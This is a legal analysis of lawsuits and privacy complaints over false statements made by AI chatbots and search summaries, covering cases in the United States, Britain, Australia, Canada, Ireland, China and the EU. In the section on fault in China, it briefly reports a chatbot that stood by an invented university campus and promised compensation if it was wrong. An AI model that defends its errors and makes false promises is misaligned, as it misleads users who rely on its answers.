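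According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), none of the four sources that Google linked reported such a lawsuit, and two didn't mention Wolf River at all. One of those two was the attorney general's announcement, which listed ten parties to the real case. Google's model most likely added Wolf River as an eleventh.

The texts also contradicted one another. One dated the lawsuit to April 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and described Wolf River as a lender, although it makes no loans. A third mentioned court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. These contradictions help Wolf River show the statements were unreliable, but they make it harder to establish which version a particular customer read.

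On that point the company has unusually good evidence. On 5 March 2025 a customer sent one of its sales representatives a screenshot of Google's text. The complaint also lists business that the company lost in the space of nine days:

- On 3 March a customer cancelled a contract for $39,680 and mentioned lawsuits that came up when he googled the company.
- On 4 March a potential customer turned down a $26,400 proposal after reading online about the attorney general's supposed lawsuit.
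- On 5 March a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the statements were false.
- On 11 March a non-profit organisation cancelled solar and lighting projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office.

The $150,000 cancellation suggests that correcting an accusation may achieve little once someone has read it. Google's text also did indirect damage. One version advised readers who felt misled to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did. A Reddit user repeated the false claim, and someone who had just interviewed for a job at Wolf River replied that they saw "major red flags".

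The complaint also cites Google's autocomplete as evidence. Google suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name, and according to Google's help page, such suggestions reflect real searches. This is some evidence that other people had searched for the lawsuit, though the company's worried employees had presumably searched for it too.

#### How much Wolf River wants

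The lost deals add up to about $390,000. Those are contract prices, so the lost profit would be smaller, because Wolf River didn't have to buy and install the equipment. The much larger sums in news reports come from other documents, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes:

| Document | Sum |
|---|---|
| Complaint, March 2025 | More than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts |
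| Letter sent with the complaint, March 2025 | $24.7 million in losses for 2024 |
| Initial disclosures to Google, June 2025 | About $110 million to $210 million |

The complaint's figure is a formality, since Minnesota's rules let a claimant ask for "more than $50,000" and leave the exact amount to the jury. The other two figures are compatible because the letter gives one year's financial loss and the disclosures estimate damages for the whole case. The higher range presumably also covers later losses and lasting harm to the company's reputation. The letter claimed presumed damages on top of the $24.7 million.

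The documented deals don't directly support either of the big numbers. They all date from March 2025, while the $24.7 million is for 2024. Wolf River's sales staff noticed an unusual rise in cancellations in late 2024, and former customers blamed Google's results, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* To support the $24.7 million figure, the company will probably need an expert to estimate what it would have sold without the false statements. Google can argue that some customers left for other reasons, such as bad reviews or expensive loans.

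#### Back in state court

Because of the letter, Google also lost the chance to keep the case in federal court. Large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because they believe federal judges dismiss more cases. Google had 30 days to move this one after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. It received the letter on 14 March 2025 but waited until 9 June to move the case. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that the demand for $24.7 million had made the stakes clear enough, and he returned the case to the state court in Ramsey County. By 15 November, the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞 had found no report of a ruling on the merits there (*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？*, 2026).

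The Volokh Conspiracy considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears to have tangible losses and not to be a public figure. But Wolf River faces an obstacle that the bookkeeper wouldn't, because Minnesota's highest court held in Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune (1985) that a company suing a media defendant must prove actual malice if the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest. Google would first have to persuade the court that it counts as a media defendant, which would be awkward because it told a Munich court that it was only displaying other people's information.

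In other respects a company can prove harm more easily than an individual can. Wolf River had numbered contracts with prices, and its salespeople could ask customers why they were leaving. A rejected job applicant has nothing comparable. But a company can't suffer emotional distress, although Wolf River's complaint alleges "humiliation and embarrassment". Volokh reported in 2025 that four of Wolf River's officers, whom some of the Overviews had named, had joined the case in an amended complaint, so the court may have to consider harm to individuals as well.

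### Starbuck v. Meta

Robby Starbuck sued Meta six months before he sued Google, and the Meta case ended before any judge considered his losses. In April 2025 he alleged in a Delaware court that Meta's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The chatbot also allegedly called him a white nationalist and recommended that he lose custody of his children, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. He had found out in August 2024, when an X user posted several of the outputs. Unlike Holmen, Starbuck therefore had evidence from the start that somebody else had read them.

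Starbuck asked for $5 million. On 8 August 2025 he and Meta announced a settlement under which he would advise the company on reducing political bias and hallucinations in its AI. CNN's Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta declined to comment on the financial terms or on whether it was paying him for the advice. Starbuck said his main aim was to fix the problem for everybody.

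The settlement is weak evidence of what a court would have awarded. Companies settle to avoid legal costs and discovery, and Meta may have had political reasons too. Duffy describes a broader shift to the right at the company that year, and Starbuck's campaigns had already put pressure on other large companies. A private person falsely accused of the same things would have had far less bargaining power, and Meta would be unlikely to have wanted them as an adviser.

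### Battle v. Microsoft and the terms of service

A claimant can also lose the chance of a public ruling by having an account with the developer. Jeffery Battle, the man whose details Bing had combined with those of a convicted terrorist, sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer and demanded $25 million, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. He also wanted Bing to stop producing the false text.

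He had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and Microsoft required every accountholder to accept its terms. By the time of the lawsuit, those terms included an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a judge and jury and leaves very little room for appeal. The clause's definition of a dispute was "as broad as it can be" and covered any claim about Microsoft's services, including Bing and Copilot, under any legal theory.

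*Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, shows how Microsoft bound the plaintiff, Battle, to the current version of its terms. Whenever the terms changed, users saw a notice on their screens and had to click "Next" to continue. Microsoft's records showed that Battle clicked through one of these updates on 12 October 2023, three months after he had sued. He complained that Microsoft was introducing new agreements during the lawsuit, but Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby saw no evidence of fraud, and the August 2022 version contained essentially the same arbitration clause. Users could reject a change to the clause only by mailing a signed letter within 30 days.

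Judge Griggsby reasoned that Battle's claims arose from his own use of Bing and Copilot. This seems doubtful for a defamation claim. Any harm Bing did to his reputation occurred when other people searched for his name, and they would have seen the same text even if he had never opened an account. Battle didn't make that argument effectively, and the judge noted that he hadn't substantively answered Microsoft's main points.

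A lawyer might have done better, though perhaps not in Maryland. In 2020 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland enforced a broad arbitration clause in a mobile phone contract against a customer who sued a satellite television company over marketing calls. The television company had joined the phone company's corporate group only after she signed. About a month later, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to apply the same kind of clause in a nearly identical case. A claimant in California may therefore have a better chance of staying in court.

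On 23 October 2024 Griggsby ordered arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. Under the terms, an arbitrator can award Battle the same damages as a court, but can't grant relief that would affect people outside the dispute. Microsoft might argue that this limit rules out changing what everyone sees when they search for Battle. When Haynes Boone checked the court's docket, it didn't show whether the arbitration had finished.

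People who only want to know what a chatbot tells others about them can face the same problem, because finding out may require opening an account and accepting its terms, including any arbitration clause. If they ask a friend to look instead, the friend's reading may not count as publication, because courts often treat claimants as having agreed to the statement being shown to someone they sent to look.

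### How the cases have ended

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2025) listed six American defamation suits against developers in November 2025. By June 2026 the count had reached nine in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). These eight appear to make up nearly all of them:

| Claimant and defendant | Alleged statement | Stage | Outcome |
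|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, radio host, v. OpenAI | He embezzled money from a gun rights foundation | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI won; no appeal reported by mid-November 2026 |
| Jeffery Battle, veteran and aerospace educator, v. Microsoft | He was a convicted terrorist | Arbitration ordered, October 2024 | None made public |
| Robby Starbuck, activist, v. Meta | He took part in the Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 | Advisory role; financial terms undisclosed |
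| Wolf River Electric, a company, and four officers v. Google | The attorney general had sued the company | Returned to state court, January 2026 | No ruling on the merits reported by mid-November 2026 |
| Robby Starbuck v. Google | He committed sexual assault and other crimes | Survived a motion to dismiss, July 2026 | Undecided |
| James Keene, author, v. Google | He was serving a life sentence, in one version for murder | Partly survived a motion to dismiss, September 2026; complaint amended in October | Undecided |
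| Two related suits, one involving Sergii Grybniak, whom the US financial regulator had charged | AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents | New in June 2026 | None reported at that time |

In *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), the law firm Benesch says that the available remedies fall short of the harm false outputs do, and that early claims struggle when the claimant can't prove harm. That is true of Walters, but his is the only case in the table that a court has decided on its merits. Wolf River will be a much better test of whether proving harm is the main obstacle.

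A brief news search on 6 December 2026 found no award of damages against a developer in these or any other American cases. Such a search wouldn't reveal any confidential payment that Meta made to Starbuck or that an arbitrator ordered for Battle.

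## Claims in Australia, Canada, Ireland, Britain and China

Claimants in Australia, Canada, Ireland and Britain normally don't have to prove that a statement was false or that the company was at fault, as American claimants usually do. The basic rules in these countries come from English common law or closely resemble it. A claimant must still show that the words are damaging, are about the claimant and reached someone else. The court then presumes that the words are false, so a developer whose model had invented a conviction would have to prove that the conviction existed.

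A publisher's good faith is no defence either. In Hulton v Jones (1910), an English newspaper printed a comic sketch about Artemus Jones, a Peckham churchwarden in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said that the character was invented. A barrister named Artemus Jones sued, friends testified that they had thought the sketch was about him, and the House of Lords let him keep damages of £1,750. In Newstead v London Express (1940), a newspaper accurately reported that Harold Newstead, a Camberwell man of thirty, had gone to prison for bigamy, but it was still liable to another Harold Newstead of about the same age in the same district. The jury awarded him only a farthing. Bing made a similar mistake when it attributed to Jeffery Battle the conviction of a man with nearly the same name.

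Under these rules, Robby Starbuck and James Keene wouldn't have to show what Google's staff knew, even though they are public figures. Some defences do depend on the publisher's conduct. In England, for example, a publisher can escape liability if it reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. A newspaper can call its editor to explain that belief, but a developer usually has no such witness. The lack of a human author, which hinders claimants in America, would therefore make this defence harder for a developer to establish.

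### The serious-harm threshold

Rules this generous to claimants can encourage lawsuits over trivial remarks. Since the Defamation Act 2013, a statement has counted as defamatory in England and Wales only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business that trades for profit, that harm must be serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove the harm as a fact. Judges consider who read the words and what effect they had, as well as how damaging the words are. Scotland and most Australian states adopted similar tests in 2021.

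Canada and Ireland have traditionally let individuals sue without meeting such a threshold. In Ontario, however, when the speech concerns a matter of public interest, a judge can dismiss the claim early unless the harm is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the speech.

### Brian Hood and OpenAI

Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, a district northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022. ChatGPT falsely named him as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had exposed and falsely stated that he had been to prison. ThePrint's *Australian mayor readies world’s 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content* reported in 2023 that he might sue if OpenAI did not correct the claims. His lawyers gave the company 28 days to do so. Australian publishers normally have the same period to offer amends after a formal complaint, which claimants in most states must send before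 they sue.

Hood seemed to have a good case. The accusation was serious, especially for an elected official, and he did not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Australian law on who counts as a publisher would also have helped him. In Fairfax Media v Voller (2021), the High Court held that media companies had published strangers' comments on their Facebook pages by encouraging and facilitating them, whether or not the companies knew what the comments said. A year later, it held in Google v Defteros that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it, but ChatGPT had produced the accusation against Hood itself.

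Serious harm would have been harder to prove. Hood would have needed evidence of how many people had asked ChatGPT about him and what they thought afterwards. Many people knew about the false claim by April 2023, but most had learned of it from news reports that also said it was false.

Hood never sued. The case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than he could afford, according to The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*. "To be blunt, cost was a huge factor," he said. An Australian claimant who loses can normally also expect to pay much of the other side's legal costs. 報新聞, citing a Canberra Times report of February 2024, reports that OpenAI had by then changed how its newer version of ChatGPT described him, while the older version showed an error message when asked about him. Hood had therefore obtained much of what his letter demanded,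 so he had less reason to pay for a test case.

### Ashley MacIsaac and Google

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Nova Scotia fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that he had learned of the false claims about him when the First Nation confronted him with a Google AI Overview. According to MacIsaac, the Overview contained claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

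He sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He also claimed that Google was responsible for the "foreseeable republication" of the Overview, a phrase quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. Under common law, a publisher can be liable when others repeat its statement if it should have expected them to.

MacIsaac's claim looked like one of the strongest by an individual so far. He could name a reader who had acted on the output, and he had lost a concert because of it. Canadian courts presume harm in libel cases, and he did not have to prove fault. Google's best argument would probably have been that it was not the publisher. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in Crookes v Newton (2011) that a hyperlink alone does not publish the page it leads to, but an AI Overview is a new text.

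No court decided any of this, because MacIsaac's side ended the lawsuit by filing a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026 (105.9 The Region, 2026). Such notices don't normally give reasons, so the filing isn't evidence that his claim was weak or that Google paid him.

### Dave Fanning, Microsoft and BNN

On 11 October 2023, Microsoft's news site MSN showed an article headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct" with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a presenter at the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. According to The Irish Times' *RTÉ’s Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024), the man on trial was someone else, who was later acquitted and whom the press may not name.

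The page could be defamatory even if its text was accurate, because readers would infer from the photograph whom the text was about. The accused's anonymity made this worse, because readers had no name to compare with the face.

Microsoft's defence depends partly on who combined the two. Fanning's barrister told the High Court in January 2024 that an AI news-aggregation program might have malfunctioned, RTÉ reported. MediaPost's *AI Garages*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, describes an AI chatbot paraphrasing another outlet's article for the now-defunct news operation BNN Breaking. Microsoft can argue that it only carried someone else's page if BNN's software chose the photograph, but that defence would be much weaker if Microsoft's own software added it.

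Mr Justice Cian Ferriter allowed Fanning to serve the claim on BNN in Hong Kong after hearing only Fanning's side. Before deciding about Microsoft's American parent, the judge wanted to know whether anyone had published the article on MSN services outside Ireland or under the parent's control. A brief search found no report of a later ruling. Even if Fanning wins, the case may offer little guidance on chatbots, because MSN showed one fixed page to many readers for several hours. A judgment against BNN could also be hard to collect.

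### A chatbot answer with one reader in Britain

Suppose an employer in Leeds asks a chatbot about the bookkeeper from the earlier examples, reads the invented guilty plea and withdraws a job offer, and nobody else has seen the answer.

One reader can be enough for serious harm as well as for publication. English judges have repeatedly said that serious harm isn't decided by counting readers, because a single reader may have great power over the claimant's life. The bookkeeper would have a good argument if the employer admitted that it acted because of the answer.

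English courts can also stop a claim that is too small to justify the cost of a trial. In Jameel v Dow Jones (2005), the Court of Appeal stopped a case over an online article that only five people in England had read, three of whom were connected to the claimant. The bookkeeper's claim should avoid this outcome because she lost her job, but a court might stop a claim over an AI answer that only a friend had read.

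The developer would then look for a defence for intermediaries, and the main ones fit badly:

- A website operator has a defence under the Defamation Act 2013 if it did not post the statement itself. This exists for sites that carry users' comments, and no user wrote the accusation.
- The same Act stops courts from hearing claims against anyone who isn't the author, editor or publisher, unless suing one of those people isn't reasonably practicable. An invented conviction has no other author to sue.
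- The Defamation Act 1996 protects distributors that took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a problem, but it excludes authors, editors and commercial publishers.
- The hosting rules in the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002 protect companies that store information provided by a user.

An older English ruling gives the developer a better argument. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of extracts in its search results, because software had produced them without human input. Software produces a chatbot's answers in the same way. But the extracts contained words that other people had written and could be sued for. A court could therefore confine the ruling to search results, as the Munich court did with German precedents on search engines.

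If an English court instead followed Eady's reasoning, what the developer knew would matter. In Tamiz v Google (2013), the Court of Appeal thought Google might have become a publisher of comments on a blog it hosted once it had received a complaint and had time to remove them. The bookkeeper could then sue over answers the model gave after the developer had time to act on her complaint, but not over the earlier answer that lost her the job.

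### Li Xiaoliang v Baidu

Chinese claimants generally have to show fault, and Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer, has done so. Baidu, China's largest search engine, displayed an AI answer saying he had received a three-year prison sentence, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The answer referred to a defendant convicted of causing an explosion and linked to a criminal judgment against a man with the same name.

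The false answer appeared on 30 September 2024 in response to a search for how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to. When asked how long ago he had left prison, Baidu's model correctly replied that this was probably a misunderstanding and that he was still practising. Baidu told the appeal court that Li's wording had caused the error. Li replied that he would never have searched for his own sentence, and had only clicked on phrases that Baidu recommended.

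Baidu also argued that the information came from other websites, that its model had limited ability to tell people with the same name apart, and that it could not have foreseen the harm. The trial court found Baidu at fault because its AI had combined the text and the photograph into something that clearly referred to Li, but did not hold it liable for the search suggestions. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in 法治日报's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), argues that Baidu could not rely on the protection for platforms because it had generated new false content, and that it could have taken precautions with something as risky as a criminal accusation.

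Li had asked Baidu to post an apology at the top of its home page for eight months, and to pay 150,000 yuan for lost work plus compensation for distress. He got a written apology and no money, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. Another professor in the same article praises this restraint, contrasting it with large awards in some foreign cases. But no American award against a developer for a false output is known, so the contrast doesn't hold for defamation by AI.

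Baidu did not apologise within the ten days allowed, so Li had to apply for enforcement. Red Star News (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reported on 22 September that he had received the apology, which described hallucinations as hard to avoid anywhere in the world. Baidu has asked for a retrial. Its chatbot has stopped answering questions about Li. When the outlet's reporter asked who he was, the chatbot replied that there were no relevant results, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li complains that this also affects everyone else with his name.

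### What fault means in China

China's best-known ruling on hallucinations concerns a university campus rather than a person's reputation. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot's output maintained that the answer was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he entered the university's own information, the output acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province.

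The court dismissed Liang's claim in January 2026, holding that an AI cannot make a promise on its own behalf or on the company's. Sixth Tone reports that the court also found Liang had not shown actual harm. According to the same report, it rejected strict liability because developers have limited control over answers and such a rule could hold back innovation. The ruling gives little guidance on how a court should treat someone like Li, who never had a chance to correct the answer before other people saw it.

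On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued guidance to judges on AI disputes. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the guidance is not new law but carries considerable practical authority. The guidance makes ordinary fault the default rule for harm involving AI, so the claimant generally has to prove fault. To assess fault, judges should consider how risky the system was, what the company did to prevent harm, and whether it could foresee and control the danger. These factors resemble those in an American negligence claim about careless design.

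A company that learns its model is producing content that violates someone's personality rights, which include reputation, must also promptly stop it or pay for the resulting harm. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), published in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, compares this to the notice-and-removal rule for online platforms. Liability for the first false answer, before anyone has complained, is less clear. If judges treat notice as the only basis for liability, the company will not have to pay for that answer. If they also apply the general fault rule, a claimant could argue that the company should have checked criminal accusations in advance. Li's case doesn't settle the point, because he had sent Baidu's legal department a letter three days before the answer in question.

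Users can also be liable. The guidance covers people who deliberately prompt a model to produce harmful content, and the Beijing Internet Court (2026) has held a careless user responsible. He had asked an AI to write a video script about a livestreamer's death, and published the script's allegation that the livestreamer's team had pushed him to work against medical advice. The court held that the user should have checked the claim, and ordered him to apologise and pay some compensation. The livestreamer's agency brought the case, so it too concerned an organisation's reputation.

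Even successful claimants may receive little money. 徐 (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that damages for chatbot answers should be low because each answer usually reaches few people, and that developers shouldn't pay for harm further downstream. On that view, damages might not cover the bookkeeper's lost job. 徐 also proposes that the developer send a correction to the users who saw the false statement. That would help her more than a written apology, provided it reached the employer before the job went to someone else.

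### The same invented conviction in each country

The bookkeeper's case would differ considerably depending on where she lived. The table covers the situation where she can prove that one employer read the answer, believed it and withdrew the offer.

| | Who must prove truth or falsity | Must she prove fault? | What harm must she show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The developer must prove truth | No, if the developer counts as the publisher | Serious harm to her reputation |
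| Australia | The developer must prove truth | No, if the developer counts as the publisher | Serious harm in most states |
| Canada | The developer must prove truth | No, if the developer counts as the publisher | None; the court presumes it |
| Ireland | The developer must prove truth | No, if the developer counts as the publisher | None; the court presumes it |
| China | Not entirely clear; the Beijing court expected the publisher to support its claims | Yes, including by showing that the developer ignored a notice | Damage to her reputation; money is a separate question |
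| United States | Usually she must prove falsity | Yes, at least negligence | Often actual injury, unless the court presumes harm |

Suppose she complained the day after losing the job, and the developer blocked the accusation within an hour. In China, she might recover nothing because the developer responded quickly. In the four common-law countries, she could still sue over what the employer had read, and the quick response would at most reduce her damages. A German court could order the developer not to repeat the statement even if the developer was not at fault, but she would need a separate claim for her lost wages.

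The common-law countries therefore look best for her, but a judgment there may be hard to enforce. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won in the United States anyway. The judgment must also be consistent with Section 230. Otherwise, she would have to collect from the developer's assets outside the United States. That should be possible with a company like Google, which has large offices in London, Dublin, Sydney and Toronto, but it could be very difficult with a smaller one.

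## The European duty to keep personal data accurate

Arve Hjalmar Holmen has an easier case under the GDPR than in defamation, because he doesn't have to show that anyone else read ChatGPT's false murder story about him. To ask for a correction, he only has to show that OpenAI is responsible for the output and that it contains inaccurate personal data about him. He doesn't have to prove fault or harm such as a lost job, though he would have to prove some harm to claim damages.

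The accuracy principle is difficult to enforce. The privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints accusing OpenAI of breaching it, and the Italian data protection authority made the same accusation. None of the three proceedings is known to have led to a decision on whether OpenAI breached the principle.

### Is a fabricated statement personal data?

Information counts as personal data only if it relates to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this requirement broadly in Nowak (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The murder story meets this test because its content names Holmen and describes his supposed crimes.

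False data about a person can still be personal data, since people could hardly have a right to correct it otherwise. A working party of European regulators made the same point in 2007. The story about Holmen identifies him by his full name and home town, though a developer might object that it describes an imaginary man with the same name. That objection is stronger for common names, because an invented crime by a John Smith with no address or job may not identify anyone.

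The privacy lawyers Meyerdierks and Jansen argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that whether a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. Under their test, a thriller written at a user's request, in which a real minister poisons a rival, would contain no personal data. It makes sense to treat the thriller differently from a factual claim, but perhaps not in this way, because the minister would also lose every other protection in the GDPR. A regulator could instead accept that the text is personal data and find that fiction isn't inaccurate. Holmen's case doesn't raise this problem, because he asked who he was and got an answer that read like a news report.

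### Who has to answer for it

The duty of accuracy falls on the controller, which for ChatGPT is almost certainly OpenAI. The company chooses the training data and decides how ChatGPT responds to questions about people, while the user only chooses the question.

It doesn't matter much that no employee saw the output. In Google Spain (2014), the Court of Justice held that Google was a controller because it decided what its search engine was for and how it worked. Google had argued that it was not a controller because the search engine indexed everything without picking out personal data.

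A more recent ruling makes it even harder for a developer to avoid being treated as a controller. In Russmedia (December 2025), an anonymous user of a Romanian advertising site placed an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint. The Court still held that the site's operator was a controller of the data in the ad, and that the EU's protection for hosts did not excuse it from its GDPR duties. A developer whose model writes the false text has a weaker argument than a site that carries someone else's. The Court also required such sites to check ads before publication, but only those containing sensitive data, so the ruling doesn't show that a developer must check every output in advance.

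Those who use a model's output can also become controllers of the personal data in it. If an employer copies a false accusation from a chatbot into a job applicant's file, the employer becomes responsible for the accuracy of that file, whatever the developer does about its model.

### Accurate for what purpose

Whether data are accurate depends partly on what they are for. In Nowak, the Court of Justice said that a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong exam answers. The script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and wrong answers are an accurate record of that. Britain's data protection regulator applied the same idea to generative AI in April 2024. It suggested that a model that helps game designers invent storylines may not need accurate outputs, even when they mention real people, but a model that summarises customer complaints does.

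This gives developers a good argument. A language model produces probable text, and the company tells users that the text may be wrong. On this view, an output resembles the exam script because it accurately records what the model predicts, including its errors. The developer then owes people transparency, meaning an honest explanation of how the text is produced and how often it is wrong. Developers can also argue that a strict duty might force chatbots to stop discussing people at all, because no developer can guarantee that a model will never make a false statement about a person.

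OpenAI took a similar position in Italy, where the data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, charged it in January 2024 with breaching the accuracy principle. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises the company's defence. OpenAI said that it had warned users about errors since ChatGPT's launch and that no one could make a language model 100% accurate. It said it was improving accuracy to make answers more useful, not because anyone should rely on ChatGPT as an accurate source. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models hallucinated less than those of its main competitors.

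noyb answers that a warning doesn't suspend the duty. In the Holmen complaint, noyb treats the warning in OpenAI's terms as an admission that the model cannot comply with the law. The GDPR lists transparency and accuracy as separate principles, and a controller has to meet both. Otherwise a credit agency could print "may contain errors" on its reports and stop checking them.

According to the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in May 2024 that OpenAI processes data to train a model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But the taskforce thought users were likely to take the outputs as accurate. It concluded that warnings help prevent misunderstandings but don't release the company from the accuracy principle.

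The exam comparison also fails because an examiner reads a script to find out what the candidate got wrong, whereas a neighbour who asks ChatGPT about Holmen wants to know who he is. The comparison is weaker still for products that search the web and cite sources. noyb therefore has the better legal argument, but that doesn't mean every false output breaks the law, because the accuracy principle requires reasonable steps rather than perfect results.

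### What a person can demand

Three provisions deal with inaccurate data, and they don't ask the same thing of the company:

| Provision | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle | Always, even if nobody has complained | Take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay |
| Article 16, rectification | When the person asks | Correct the data without undue delay |
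| Article 17, erasure | When the person asks and has a ground, such as unlawful processing | Delete the data, unless an exception applies, such as freedom of expression |

The accuracy principle requires a company to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data, but a person's right to have an error corrected isn't limited in this way. A company with good general precautions may therefore meet the principle and still have to correct a particular error when the person asks. It normally has one month to respond, and the person can ask it to restrict its use of the data while it checks their accuracy. It must also pass the correction on to everyone who received the data from it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

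It is still unsettled which steps are reasonable before anyone complains. The answer probably depends on how well a safeguard works, what it costs and how serious the possible errors are, since an invented murder conviction justifies more effort than a wrong job title.

Some privacy measures may make models less accurate. OpenAI told the Garante that, to limit its use of data about ordinary people, its models learn only from information that appears several times on the web. Such models will have less information about private individuals, and models are more likely to invent facts when they have little information about a subject. The measure could therefore make false statements about people like Holmen more common, unless the developer also trains the model to decline questions about them.

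Once someone complains, the company may want proof that the statement is false. In a 2022 case against Google, two people who had managed investment companies wanted it to stop linking to articles they said were inaccurate. The Court of Justice held that they had to supply the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, but did not have to win a court case against the publisher first, and that Google did not have to investigate by itself. Holmen could easily meet this standard, because his sons are alive and he can show that he has no criminal record. A developer also has less reason than a search engine to expect such leniency, because the developer's own model produced the statement.

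A company can't necessarily refuse to correct personal data just because it has no procedure for doing so. In Deldits (March 2025), a refugee in Hungary asked the authorities to correct the sex recorded for him in the asylum register. Hungary had no procedure for legally recognising a change of gender, but the Court of Justice held that this gap in national law could not limit his right to rectification. That obstacle was legal, however, and the Court might be more sympathetic to a company that faces a real technical one.

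Some outputs also have no clear correct version. A company can replace a wrong birth date with the right one, though the person may have to disclose it first. But there is nothing to replace the false claim that Holmen committed murders, so he needs the model to stop making it.

### Where the data sit

Personal data could exist in a model's output, its training data, or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A filter that blocks the false text may be enough to meet the accuracy duty if only the output counts as personal data, but a regulator could order the company to change the model if the weights contain personal data too.

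Searching the training data won't turn up a fabricated statement, since no document contains it. Even genuine information about a person is hard to find there. The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a case that began in the Netherlands, in which someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used for training. OpenAI replied that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's, but such a search would miss other mentions. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The Commission closed the case in May 2025 after hearing nothing more from the complainant.

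The main dispute is whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models contain none. It reasoned that training splits text into fragments called tokens, and the model keeps only the statistical relationships between them. On this view, people could demand correction or erasure of inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself. The authority also thought that a company could lawfully use a model even if training the model had broken the law. OpenAI had made a related argument at an Italian hearing in April 2024, saying that its model consisted of strings of numbers and code and was not a database.

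The weakness of this argument is that people can store information in a form that nobody can read directly. A compressed file is unreadable until a program unpacks it, but it still contains the documents. If a model gives a politician's correct birth date every time someone asks, it is hard to argue that the model doesn't contain the date.

The European Data Protection Board rejected Hamburg's general answer in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at Ireland's request, and said that regulators must examine each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract those data from it or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The test covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model might still pass, but its developer must be able to document why.

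The Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a model's weights count as personal data. In a September 2025 case involving the EU's Single Resolution Board, it held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people concerned but not for one that can't. This might help a company that only stores a model's weights argue that it holds no personal data, but it helps a developer much less, because the developer can ask its own model about people.

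Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Because both rulings interpret copyright law, they are only rough guides to the GDPR.

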